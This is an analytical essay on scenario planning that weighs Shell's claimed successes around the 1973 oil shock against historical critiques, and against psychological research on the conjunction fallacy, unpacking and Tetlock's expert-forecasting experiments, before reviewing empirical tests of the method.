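# Scenario planning as a foresight method: the evidence and the criticisms

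## What scenario planning is, and the case for it from Shell

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for an unpredictable future. Its users write several contrasting accounts of how the coming years might go and ask how a plan would fare in each. *The Man Who Saw the Future*, by the business journalist Art Kleiner (2003), traces the method to the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, began telling short stories about the ways hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. A related practice developed in France at about the same time. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell adopted the method around 1970 and made it famous. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) cites a US government estimate that 85% of the scenario studies in one survey derived from Shell's process.

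Practitioners, especially those from Shell, say scenario planning improves decisions. Psychologists who study judgment respond that detailed stories about the future distort people's sense of what is likely. Both claims could be true, since a method could improve decisions even if it made people worse at judging likelihood.

### Terms, and a small example

A scenario describes a way the future could unfold, though not necessarily a likely one. Scenario planning means building several contrasting scenarios and using them to examine plans or decisions. A forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is, and anyone can score it against the outcome. "Oil will cost more than $5 a barrel in 1975" is a forecast. So is "there is a 30% chance that oil will cost more than $5", although judging the forecaster takes many such statements. Someone who writes a scenario in which oil passes $5 makes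 neither claim. Shell describes its scenarios on its website as "absolutely not predictions or expectations of what will happen".

One of Shell's earliest exercises shows how the method works. Pierre Wack, an economist at Shell's French company who later led the scenario team in London from 1971 to 1981, described it in *Scenarios* (*Harvard Business Review*, 1985). The exercise started from two questions that nobody in France could answer around 1970. These were whether natural gas, the only fuel able to compete with oil, would be plentiful, and whether the government would loosen rules that favoured national oil companies and held down Shell's market share. Two possible answers to each question give four scenarios. Suppose, as an invented example, that Shell wants to build a large new refinery in France.

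| | Gas is scarce | Gas is plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| **The rules loosen** | Shell wins customers in a growing oil market, and the refinery runs full | Shell wins customers from rivals but loses others to gas, and the refinery struggles |
| **The rules stay** | Oil demand grows but the rules hold Shell back, and the refinery runs partly idle | Demand is weak and the rules hold Shell back, and the refinery loses money |

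The plan does well in only one of the four scenarios. It could still be a good plan, since nobody has said how likely each scenario is. But the managers now know which conditions it depends on, and they may look for a plan that does well in more of the scenarios, such as a smaller refinery with spare land beside it.

Wack saw little value in the exercise at first. He wrote that combining obvious uncertainties gave only obvious and conflicting strategies. He came to value it because the planners, while studying the uncertainties closely, found that some outcomes were already settled. He called these "predetermined elements" and compared them to the flood that follows downstream within days of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. They became the core of his method. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, the two-by-two grid that many people now take for the Shell method was never central at Shell.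 Peter Schwartz, who ran the Shell team in the early 1980s, later spread the grid through a consultancy, Global Business Network.

### Three questions that need different evidence

Arguments about scenario planning tend to conflate three questions, which are whether scenarios change decisions, whether they improve them, and whether they make people's judgments of probability more or less accurate. The answers can differ. A company might cancel a refinery because of a scenario, be wrong to cancel it, and end up with a worse idea of the odds than before.

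Researchers can use records and interviews to check whether a decision changed, and can score stated probabilities against events to check whether judgments became more accurate. It is much harder to establish whether decisions got better, because outcomes also depend on luck. For example, a refinery with an 80% chance of earning $100 million and a 20% chance of losing $50 million is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = $70 million on average. A board that cancels the project after reading a gloomy scenario has, on those figures, made the worse choice, but it will look farsighted if the loss would in fact have occurred. To separate skill from luck, researchers would need many decisions, similar companies that did not use scenarios, or a way to assess each decision by what its makers could have known at the time.

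### What Shell's planners said before the oil shock

Wack wrote that forecasts were dangerous because they were often right. People came to rely on them, and then the world changed and the forecasts failed just when they mattered most. Shell's own forecasting system, the Unified Planning Machinery, looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue.

Shell's top management received its first scenarios in 1971. The four scenarios assumed, respectively, no surprises, a tripling of the oil-producing governments' tax take, low economic growth, and a shift from oil to coal and nuclear power. Each was internally consistent, but the managers could do nothing with them. The planners then looked at the interests of the producing countries, asking how much oil each had and how much oil money it could usefully spend. No country had plenty of both oil and uses for the money. Iran's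 reserves would start to fall, so it would want higher prices rather than higher output. "If we were Iranian," Wack remarked, "we would behave the same way." Saudi Arabia had vast reserves but a small economy, so it would earn more than it could spend and had good reason to leave its oil in the ground.

In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, an oil supply disruption arrived around 1975, and the scenarios differed in whether private companies, governments, or nobody dealt with it. In the B family, there was enough oil. Wack designed the B scenarios so that readers would see how implausible they were. One of them, known as "three miracles", required huge discoveries everywhere at once, producers willing to drain their reserves for money they could not use, and no war or accident to interrupt supply. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding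 enough oil at 30% in each province. If the finds were independent, the chance of success in even three provinces would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%.

Wack wanted the scenarios to change what he called managers' "mental model", the assumptions about how the world works from which they made their decisions. He thought a scenario that left those assumptions unchanged would have little effect. The 1972 set largely failed by that standard. Managers liked the presentations, but in the following months no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres were acting on the scenarios.

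By his account, the team therefore dropped the B family for 1973 and treated the disruption as certain, with only its date and size unknown. They compared the company to a canoeist who hears rapids around the bend. They warned the exploration side that it would lose most of its concessions, and the refining and marketing side that it would soon become a low-growth business. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. In October 1973 war broke out in the Middle East, Arab producers imposed an embargo, and oil prices rose sharply.

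Shell's planners did not foresee how far the oil price would rise. Michael Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, has gone back through the scenario books. In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, Jefferson (2022) reports that the highest price in the January 1973 book was $6.15 a barrel. Kleiner writes that the planners warned of prices as high as $10 during 1972 and early 1973, and that the price had reached $13 by 1975. Jefferson cites the books by page, so his figure is the safer guide to what they contained, though the planners may have mentioned higher prices in conversation. Even $6.15 was far above the $2.75 that Shell's January 1971 study treated as the upper limit for 1975.

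### Plausible, not probable

The fullest defence of the method comes from Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, who interviewed almost every surviving veteran of Shell's scenario work, along with current and former top executives. Their 2013 article sets out seven principles, and the book that followed, *The Essence of Scenarios*, sets out fifteen. Some are practical. Scenarios should challenge managers without losing their interest, include numbers as well as narrative (engineers dismiss anyone who cannot quantify), and be replaced before people grow attached to them. The best-known principle is that scenarios should be plausible rather than probable, and that their writers should not assign probabilities to them.

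Wilkinson and Kupers argue that the official view of the future in most companies leans towards optimism and familiar patterns, and that asking what is most probable tends to bring that view back. Because a scenario is a story, nobody has to be for or against it or agree with the chief executive, so managers can discuss an unwelcome possibility without first arguing about how likely it is. According to the book's epilogue, Wack also thought scenarios trained the intuition of senior people, which he considered more than gut feeling. Early on he accepted any scenario that logic could not rule out, and he dropped that rule only because it allowed too many scenarios.

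The drawback of withholding probabilities is that managers still need them. Those with the imaginary French refinery have to choose between a large plant and a small one, and the choice depends on how likely the four boxes are. If the planners don't give probabilities, the managers will supply their own, probably without writing them down. At Shell, when the team offered three scenarios, as it often did in the mid-1970s, managers were tempted to take the middle one as a best guess, and from 1989 two became the norm. Psychologists study how vivid stories affect such private estimates.

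Wack also didn't keep to the doctrine in the case that made his name. He wrote that the A family "emerged as the most likely outcome", dismissed the B family as improbable, and by 1973 regarded the disruption as certain. That is close to a forecast with the date left open. If it deserves credit, much of it should go to the patient analysis of what Iran and Saudi Arabia would want, which a good forecaster could also have done.

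Wilkinson and Kupers claim that scenario planning benefited Shell in several ways. They say its managing directors had already thought about something like the embargo when it came, and that the executive committee had scenarios of recession and recovery within days of the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008. By their account, work on sustainability that began in the mid-1980s shaped opinion across the group, and joint scenario projects helped Shell enter new markets and form joint ventures. More generally, they say, the practice gave a scattered company a common language and made its leaders more comfortable with uncertainty.

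Wilkinson and Kupers say that Shell's scenarios about a particular project or country created business value through better decisions, but that the global ones did so "only indirectly". They also say they have "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments, including the 1970s oil crises, better than other companies. This concession is striking because Wilkinson spent nearly a decade on Shell's scenario team and Kupers was a senior executive at the company. Both had reason to find such examples and unusually good access to the people who would have known of them.

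### How good is Shell as evidence?

There is fairly good evidence that scenarios changed some decisions at Shell. Jefferson, who is often critical of Wack, recalls that the team had a major influence on refining and chemicals, mainly by reducing enthusiasm for heavy investment. In 1981, when senior managers wanted a rationale for expanding refineries in Europe, he used a scenario called "Hard Times" to talk the planners out of it. But he also describes an investment that has to count against the method if the refineries count in its favour. One of the 1971 scenarios gave a much larger share to coal and nuclear energy, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, a nuclear reactor business. The head of planning at the time later said that the scenario team's work had "resulted directly" in the coal and nuclear investments. Shell concluded that the reactor could not be built profitably,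 and Gulf bought Shell out in 1981.

The oil shock is weaker evidence for scenario planning than its fame suggests. Wack says that the events of October 1973 convinced any managers who still doubted. But an embargo and a jump in the oil price would have changed minds at any oil company, with or without scenarios, and nobody has compared Shell's decisions with those of a similar firm that had none. The comparisons that do exist do not support the idea that Shell had unique foresight. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, notes that other oil companies also warned governments of coming shortages, and that a BP study had predicted trouble from OPEC, the producers' cartel, in 1967. Kleiner, an admirer, writes that everybody in the industry knew change was coming and nobody was prepared to act. On this account, Shell's advantage was that it acted on what its rivals also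 knew. That claim is reasonable, but it needs evidence about the rivals.

The number of scenarios also makes Shell's successes less impressive. Wilkinson and Kupers count six in January 1973 and two more, on the likelihood of an energy shortage, nine months later. Jefferson describes another from May 1973, which its writers called "an extreme assumption". A set that runs from easy abundance to crisis will contain something like whatever happens next. Shell has produced 34 rounds of global and energy scenarios and updates since 1971, and people remember the ones that proved right. In *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005), two of them Shell economists, list the fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s and the collapse of the Soviet Union as successes. They also acknowledge that the team underestimated the rise of China and the new scale of terrorism.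 Accounts of the 1979 oil shock conflict. Kleiner says that scenario planning alerted Shell's directors in advance, while Jefferson says that Wack and his colleague Ted Newland failed to take due notice of the danger, and that only one member of the team backed his own hunch about the fall of the Shah.

Most of this comes from people looking back on their own work, and they disagree even on the chronology. Wack places the "rapids" in the scenarios of 1973, before the embargo. Jefferson says the term was introduced in October 1974, and Cornelius and colleagues also put it in 1974, after the crisis. Jefferson has a stake too, since in his version the pessimists on the team, himself among them, were right and Wack was an "incorrigible optimist". The recollections still have some value, but documents written before the event should carry more weight.

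### The claim that scenarios lifted Shell above its rivals

In the popular account, scenarios turned Shell from a laggard into a leader. Kleiner repeats a *Forbes* nickname for Shell in the late 1960s, the "Ugly Sister" of the oil industry, and says that the energy crisis scenarios helped it become one of two breakout companies, along with Exxon. Cornelius and colleagues report in an endnote that Shell's market value was 35% below Exxon's in 1970 and 25% above it by the end of 1994. They attribute Shell's quick response to the embargo to the scenario that anticipated the first oil shock, and say that its advantage grew in the following years. Shell's anniversary book, *40 Years of Shell Scenarios* (2013), says that the company gained billions of dollars from the 1973 scenarios by selling refineries and other installations or choosing not to replace them.

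The market values show that Shell did well, but they are very little help in explaining why. Many other things affected the two oil companies over those 24 years, and Wack himself gives some of the credit for Shell's speed to its decentralised structure. The scenarios can hardly have guided the company for the whole period, since Wilkinson and Kupers report that top management largely ignored them in the 1980s. The figure in the billions is more believable, because it rests on a specific kind of decision and fits Jefferson's memories of restraint in refining. But it depends on what Shell would otherwise have done with those refineries, which nobody observed.

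The sharpest challenge comes from Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, a doctoral dissertation based on archives. Fosbrook calls a direct link between scenarios and Shell's strategy or financial success "questionable", and treats the story that they let Shell anticipate the oil crises as an urban legend. Fosbrook traces the legend to a small circle of business publishing. In 1989 a new imprint for management books commissioned Kleiner to write about Wack as a corporate heretic. Kleiner then ghostwrote the two other leading accounts, published under the names of the former Shell planners Peter Schwartz and Arie de Geus. The three accounts seem to confirm one another, but they were largely written by the same person. Turnbull, who has worked in Wack's papers, welcomes Fosbrook's skepticism but thinks it goes too far, since the papers show that Wack's work did influence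 the company. Both can be right, because Turnbull is talking about influence on decisions and Fosbrook's strongest point concerns profits.

### Scenarios as instruments of persuasion

The historian Jenny Andersson (2021) doubts that the main purpose of Shell's scenarios was to help managers make decisions. In *Ghost in a Shell*, she interprets the same Oxford archive in light of the politics of the time. OPEC was claiming control of its members' oil, poorer countries were demanding a new economic order, and *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, had persuaded many people that natural resources were running out. Western governments were considering regulation, and some British politicians were considering nationalisation. Shell needed a picture of the future in which a multinational oil company still had an honourable place. In one round of scenarios after another, Andersson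 finds the same contrast between a harmonious world organised around markets and a world of chaos and decline in which the state has taken over.

One of the documents concluded that scenarios could help to "cultivate good relations with governments". A 1979 paper on large industrial projects discussed how to overcome local people's resistance by involving them in planning. Turnbull examines in detail the May 1973 scenario, which urged oil-importing countries to save energy even though Shell sold oil. He thinks Shell hoped that if Britain could get by on less oil, it would be harder for producers to coerce and less inclined to interfere with the company. Shell's planners presented the case for saving energy to governments in October 1973. Former oil-company staff, and others on secondment, brought scenarios and the idea of conservation into policy-making under the prime minister, Edward Heath.

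Andersson's evidence is incomplete. Many of the papers carry no date or author, and an important 1988 Shell report on the greenhouse effect is missing from the collection. Such papers also show what planners wanted more clearly than what managers did with their work. But Andersson's reading also has support from Wilkinson and Kupers, who are not hostile to the method. They make gaining access to governments one of their seven principles and count it among the method's successes. If they are right, Shell benefited from its scenarios partly by influencing other people's decisions. A scenario can do that very well without improving the company's own choices or anyone's judgment of the odds.

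## The case that detailed scenarios distort judgments of probability

Psychologists have found two ways that scenarios can mislead people about probability, and critics often treat them as one. The first is the conjunction fallacy, in which adding a detail to a story makes it seem more likely, although an extra detail can never make it more likely. The second is unpacking, in which listing the ways an event could happen can make the event seem more likely, although the list doesn't change its actual probability. Unpacking sometimes corrects a mistaken estimate, but the conjunction fallacy is always an error.

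### Why a stated cause makes an outcome seem likelier

The probability that events A and B both happen can't exceed the probability that A happens, because every future in which both happen is also a future in which A happens. This rule holds whether or not the events are connected, and applying it doesn't require knowing the true probabilities.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether professional forecasters follow the rule that two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group judged the probability that the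 Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Both groups answered on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

The forecasters' mean estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together, so they rated the narrower event more than three times as likely. (These are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers.) A question about oil gave a smaller gap in the same direction, with a mean of 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices.

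No forecaster saw both versions of a question, so no individual broke the rule. Tversky and Kahneman call a gap between groups a conjunction "error", and keep the word "fallacy" for a person who directly compares a conjunction with one of its parts and still ranks the conjunction higher. They think testing separate groups is closer to ordinary working life. A manager who reads a scenario about Poland rarely has the bare outcome to compare it with.

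Their explanation is that when people think about an effect and a possible cause together, they naturally judge how strongly the cause would produce the effect. Suppose there was a 1% chance of an invasion, and a 40% chance that an invasion would end diplomatic relations. The chance of both is 0.01 × 0.40, or 0.4%. But the story brings the 40% to mind, which raises people's estimates even when they know it isn't the chance of both events.

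An experiment by Tversky and Kahneman supports this account. They described a man chosen at random from a health survey and asked which was more probable, that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of 115 students, 58% chose the pair. When the question instead paired the first man's heart attack with a second, unrelated man being over 55, the share fell to 29%. The chance of being over 55 was the same in both versions, so the link between age and heart disease must have produced much of the error, though not all of it, since 29% still made the error without that link.

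Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When it said he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. According to Tversky and Kahneman, a stated motive tends to have this effect if it explains the act, seems fairly likely and isn't the first thing that comes to mind. Scenario writers look for the same qualities. By Shell's standards, a planner who finds a believable cause that managers had overlooked has done good work, but such a cause also tends to inflate the managers' estimates of probability.

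### The inconsistency does not show which estimate is wrong

At least one of the two figures from Istanbul must be wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. The story may have led the forecasters who read about Poland to guess too high, at 0.47%, or those who read only about a diplomatic break may have failed to think of Poland and guessed too low, at 0.14%. If the true chance of a break was 1%, the scenario moved estimates closer to the truth. The two governments did not suspend relations in 1983, but that does little to show which figure was wrong, because an event with a 0.47% chance fails to happen more than 99% of the time.

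Tversky and Kahneman conclude that people overestimate the probability of events that fit a good story, underestimate the probability of events that don't, or both. They also say that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the results do not show how common such errors are elsewhere.

Their advice on scenarios is more moderate than many later critics suggest. They accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help to set bounds on a probability. They object to using scenarios as the main tool for judging how likely something is. Apart from the conjunction fallacy, they point out that relying on a single story favours outcomes reached through a series of likely steps. A plan with ten independent steps, each 90% likely to succeed, has only a 35% chance of working, yet the story of its success reads smoothly. Failure is more probable but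 harder to tell as one story, because any of the ten steps could cause it.

### How separate outcomes come to add up to more than 100%

Amos Tversky and another psychologist, Derek Koehler, published the standard account of unpacking in 1994 and called it support theory. On their account people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can lead to different answers. Each description has some amount of support, written *s*, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

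P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Now suppose that A is a general description, and that A₁ and A₂ are two separate ways it could come true. The theory adds:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Spelling out the two ways an event could happen can increase support for it, because doing so reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten. Judging each way separately can increase support further, because each one gets people's full attention.

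Suppose an analyst considers three futures for Canada: the federation stays as it is, Quebec gains new powers within it, or the country breaks up. Each has a support of 3. The analyst judges the chance of a break-up by weighing it against "anything else". If "anything else" had the full support of the other two futures, which is 6, the answer would be 3 / (3 + 6), or 33%, and the three answers would total 100%. But a vague phrase brings less to mind than two specific futures do. If its support is only 4, the answer rises to 3 / (3 + 4), or 43%. If the analyst judges the other two futures the same way, the three answers total 129%. The judged probability of the whole is then less than the sum of the judged probabilities of its parts, a pattern known as subadditivity.

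Someone who learns of a real path to a break-up that they had overlooked should raise their estimate of the probability of a break-up. The mistake is to raise it without lowering the probability of any other outcome.

### Tetlock's exercises on Canada and Japan

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested real scenario exercises on political experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The book covers two decades of forecasts by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Tetlock divides them into foxes, who draw on many ideas, and hedgehogs, who apply one big idea. Foxes usually forecast better. Scenario exercises push people to consider more possibilities, so one might expect them to help hedgehogs by making them think more like foxes.

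Tetlock asked experts for probabilities before and after they worked through detailed accounts of how Canada might fall apart or how Japan's economy might develop. The Canadian accounts became more and more specific. In one example, Quebec secedes and then the rest of the country fragments, with the Maritime provinces trying to stay with Ontario while Alberta looks to the United States. The economist Bryan Caplan, who reviewed Tetlock's book on Econlib in 2006, reports that the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards they rated every outcome as more likely, and the average expert's total for Canada was 158%.

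That figure describes only the experts who took part. The investment writer Steve LeCompte, in a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, notes that imagining a scenario raised its perceived likelihood more for specialists than for "dilettantes", Tetlock's name for well-informed people working outside their own field. The effect was also larger for foxes than for hedgehogs, and for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity, and it grew as scenarios became more detailed. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, likewise report that Tetlock led more foxes than hedgehogs to give probabilities that added up to more than one.

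The scenarios probably distorted foxes' judgments most because foxes look for reasons why a new possibility might be true, a habit that usually makes them accurate. A fox who knows Canada well can find plenty of reasons. In the terms of support theory, each future gains support as the fox thinks about it, while the futures the fox isn't considering gain none. A hedgehog with a firm theory of Canadian politics dismisses the stories that don't fit, so the hedgehog's probabilities stay more consistent. Hedgehogs benefited here by luck from a stubbornness that made them less accurate on most other questions.

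Estimates that total more than 100% are easy to correct by dividing each one by the total, but this doesn't undo the effect of the exercise. Suppose, again as an invented example, that an expert starts with a 70% chance that Canada stays as it is, 20% that Quebec gains new powers and 10% that the country breaks up. After the exercise the figures are 70%, 50% and 38%, which total 158%. Dividing by the total gives 44%, 32% and 24%. The estimated chance of a break-up has still more than doubled, simply because the expert spent time thinking about it.

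The Brier score shows how this affects accuracy. It is the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the actual results, where the outcome that occurred counts as 1 and the others as 0. A lower score means the probabilities were more accurate.

| What happens | Score before the exercise | Score after it, with the total corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Canada stays as it is | 0.14 | 0.47 |
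| Canada breaks up | 1.34 | 0.87 |

The exercise makes the expert's forecast less accurate if nothing changes and more accurate if the country breaks up, so correcting the total doesn't show whether the new numbers are better. According to LeCompte, when Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes tended to keep the relative odds they had reached during the exercise, as in the example.

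Caplan writes that the exercises led people to raise their probabilities for things that did not happen, and that accuracy fell. LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as "limited", which seems right, since two countries are a small sample. In Canada, Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty failed by only about one percentage point, and a vote the other way might have made the scenario group look accurate. The totals of 158% don't depend on how events turned out. They are good evidence that the exercise made the experts' judgments inconsistent, and weaker evidence that such exercises generally make people less accurate.

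### Imagining different pasts

In a 2001 study, Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow applied unpacking to history. They asked experts to judge how likely the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had been, at successive points, to end peacefully or in violence. Some of the experts first broke the violent endings down into kinds, such as fighting that stayed local or spread, and war with or without nuclear weapons. These experts judged violence to have been more likely than the others did, and the effect was largest among the more open-minded. As with Canada, the probabilities experts gave after considering alternative histories added up to well over 100%.

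It is harder to say that imagining a war over Cuba in October 1962 made people's judgments less accurate. People who know how a crisis ended tend to think it was bound to end that way, and imagining a war may have corrected some of that hindsight bias. There is no way to measure how much correction was needed, because the crisis can't be rerun.

Tetlock could test hindsight better with the forecasts that the experts had made years earlier. People usually remember their old forecasts as closer to the truth than they were. LeCompte reports that scenario exercises about the conditions people had actually faced partly corrected these memories, for both foxes and hedgehogs. This benefit could matter to a company that wants to learn from its own planning records.

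### Do people misunderstand the question?

Some psychologists think the conjunction experiments show a misunderstanding about words. They usually criticize a question about a woman called Linda. Tversky and Kahneman described her to 142 students as 31, outspoken, very bright and concerned with social justice as a student, then asked which was more probable, that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the feminist bank teller.

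Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that people who answer this way may be reasoning sensibly. In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean plausible, or well supported by what the listener has just heard. A listener who assumes the description of Linda was given for a reason will choose a meaning that makes the description relevant. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked how many women out of a given number would fit each statement, most of the errors disappeared.

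In a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, but 65% of students made it higher. When the question asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, the error rate fell to 25%, and to 11% among students who first estimated how many were over 55. The wording therefore matters a great deal, but these results fit two explanations. Counting may make the meaning of the question clear, or it may help people see that one group of men is part of the other.

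Other results are hard to explain as misreading. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a chosen sequence of colours came up on successive rolls of a die, and never used the word "probable". One sequence was identical to another except for an extra roll at the start, so it could never be the better bet. Of the students who played for real money, 65% chose it anyway. In another study, physicians ranked the symptoms a patient might have, and on average 91% of their direct comparisons broke the rule. Nearly all the physicians confirmed afterwards that they had read the question as intended.

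The economists Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin found in 2010 that payment and discussion reduce errors on the Linda problem. A little over half of the people who answered alone and unpaid made the error. That fell to about a third when people were offered money for the correct answer. When groups of three discussed the problem and were also offered money, only about one group in ten got it wrong. This is encouraging for scenario workshops, where people talk and have something at stake.

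But a group discussing the Linda problem sees both statements, and only one member has to notice that feminist bank tellers are bank tellers. The forecasters in Istanbul each saw only one statement, so they had nothing to compare it with. They are also unlikely to have taken "probability" to mean plausibility, since they were professionals choosing among percentages. Statistical training did not help when separate groups judged the two statements about Linda, and doctoral students in decision science answered much as beginners did. A workshop would have to supply the comparison itself, for example by asking how likely the outcome is from any cause before anyone reads the story.

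### Does colourful writing make it worse?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of vividness, which critics often blame. The phrase "a Russian invasion of Poland" is plainly worded, but it adds a claim about the world, and that claim can supply a cause or a reminder. To test vividness, an experimenter has to keep the facts the same and change only the prose.

Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed experiments on vividness in 1982 and found surprisingly little evidence that concrete language or pictures changed people's judgments, although single case histories did tend to outweigh statistics. Later work suggests that the effect depends on what the vivid writing emphasizes. Rosanna Guadagno and colleagues found in 2011 that it made a message more persuasive when it brought out the main argument, but could weaken the message when it emphasized something else. These are studies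 of persuasion, so they bear only indirectly on estimates of probability. On present evidence, removing vivid language from a scenario while keeping its chain of causes will do little to prevent distorted judgments of probability.

### If planners give no probabilities

Defenders of the Shell method can reply that this evidence is irrelevant because the experimenters asked for numbers and Shell's planners generally didn't. No experiment described here shows a manager making a worse decision after reading a scenario.

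Tversky and Kahneman think that people routinely assess causes and resemblances as they read, even when no one asks them to. If so, a scenario affects managers' sense of what is likely before they decide how much to spend on a refinery, which weakens the reply that scenario planning doesn't ask for probabilities. If no one writes the probabilities down, no one can check whether they add up.

Planners also have a reason to make their scenarios sound likely. Adrian Tschoegl, who spent six years forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank's clients, writes with Armstrong that a forecaster who presents an idea as unlikely but worth thinking about "will find his forecasts ignored". Wack's decision in 1973 to treat the disruption as certain fits that pattern.

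Using several contrasting scenarios might cancel some of the distortion. If managers gave every outcome the same attention, all the estimates might rise together and leave the relative odds roughly unchanged. In practice, scenario sets lean towards change, because people rarely hold workshops to imagine a future much like the present, and Tetlock found the largest effect for scenarios of change. He has not abandoned the method, however. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) propose that planners keep writing plausible futures and also have people judge how likely they are. Writing down the estimates can at least help people notice when the probabilities add up to more than 100%.

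## What tests of scenario planning have found

Companies have used scenario planning since about 1970, but researchers have seldom tested it. For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues searched for experiments on whether scenarios influence managers' judgment and found only three, all with students. Researchers have run more since, but they measure different things, such as participants' confidence or recommendations. These measures don't establish whether forecasts became more accurate or whether the recommendations were good.

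### Confidence

Paul Schoemaker, who studies decision-making, published the best-known experiment in 1993. MBA students estimated figures such as a company's profit margin or market share, giving a range for each that they were 90% sure contained the true value. After working through scenarios, they gave wider ranges. Schoemaker suggested that the conjunction fallacy was responsible, because a detailed story makes an extreme outcome seem more likely and people widen their range to include it. If he is right, the error that worried Tversky and Kahneman can help by offsetting people's overconfidence.

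Wider ranges help only if the old ones were too narrow, as when someone's 90% ranges contain the truth only six times in ten. If the ranges already contain it nine times in ten, widening them just makes them less informative. Schoemaker also had no control group, so the students may have widened their ranges only because they were thinking about the questions a second time.

In 1996, the psychologists Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek did use a control group, and their result seems to contradict Schoemaker's. Undergraduates forecast figures such as world population and Chicago's murder rate 50 years ahead. Those who had read one or more scenarios expressed more confidence in their forecasts than those who had read none. Phadnis and colleagues think the results might differ because of the control group, or because Schoemaker's students knew more about their topics. The two findings may not conflict,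 since a person can feel surer of a best guess and still accept that the truth might be far from it.

Phadnis and colleagues then tested people who make such decisions for a living, in day-long workshops at three American transport agencies that were choosing what to build for the next 30 years. Freight executives, company heads and government planners said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. They answered before seeing any scenario, again after discussing one scenario in detail, and once more after seeing the whole set.

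At one of the agencies, a seaport, average confidence was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after several scenarios, on a scale from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1 (certainty). Almost 70% of the individual judgments had changed, but some experts had become more confident and others less, so the average barely moved. This is evidence against the idea that scenarios reliably correct overconfidence, but it is a poor test of Schoemaker's finding because confidence in a yes-or-no recommendation differs from the width of a range.

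In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, a British team, Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), say that their own experiment, similar to Schoemaker's, failed to reproduce his result. They mention it in one sentence and give no figures, so it is weak evidence. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in a reply to critics under the same main title, announced three experiments in two forthcoming papers, including one on the conjunction fallacy as an explanation.

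One experiment from that project bears on the Shell principle that scenarios should be plausible rather than probable. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) showed 264 people diagrams of what drives Covid deaths in England and house prices in the UK. They then asked some participants for "probable" high and low values for a date six or twelve months ahead, others for "plausible" values and others for "surprising" ones.

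| Average gap between high and low house prices | "Probable" | "Plausible" | "Surprising" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple diagram | £66,000 | £100,000 | £174,000 |
| Complex diagram | £85,000 | £83,000 | £213,000 |

The word "surprising" produced clearly wider ranges for both house prices and Covid deaths. "Plausible" produced slightly wider ranges than "probable" for house prices, but the researchers found no clear difference between the two for Covid deaths. If managers hear "plausible" as another word for "probable", a facilitator who avoids talk of probability may do little to widen the range of futures they consider. However, the participants were members of the public working alone for about 20 minutes, and experienced planners might distinguish the words more sharply. The researchers also measured only the width of the ranges. Any outcome will fall within a wide enough range, and they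 did not check how often the ranges contained the actual figure.

### What people recommend

The transport workshops give better evidence that scenarios change advice. Phadnis and colleagues randomly assigned experts within each type of employer to scenarios. Each group then voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in its scenario. Across all the investments at the port, 47% of the judgments that changed became more favourable. That share was 63% for investments the group had voted useful. For those it had voted wasteful, 69% of the changed judgments became less favourable.

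The question on the form was whether the agency should make the investment, not whether it would pay off in the scenario, so the experts' advice depended partly on which scenario they received. Some of this effect may just be the experts staying consistent with their votes, since they answered the form soon after voting. But the result fits the laboratory work on stories and probability, and it is a good reason to show decision-makers more than one scenario.

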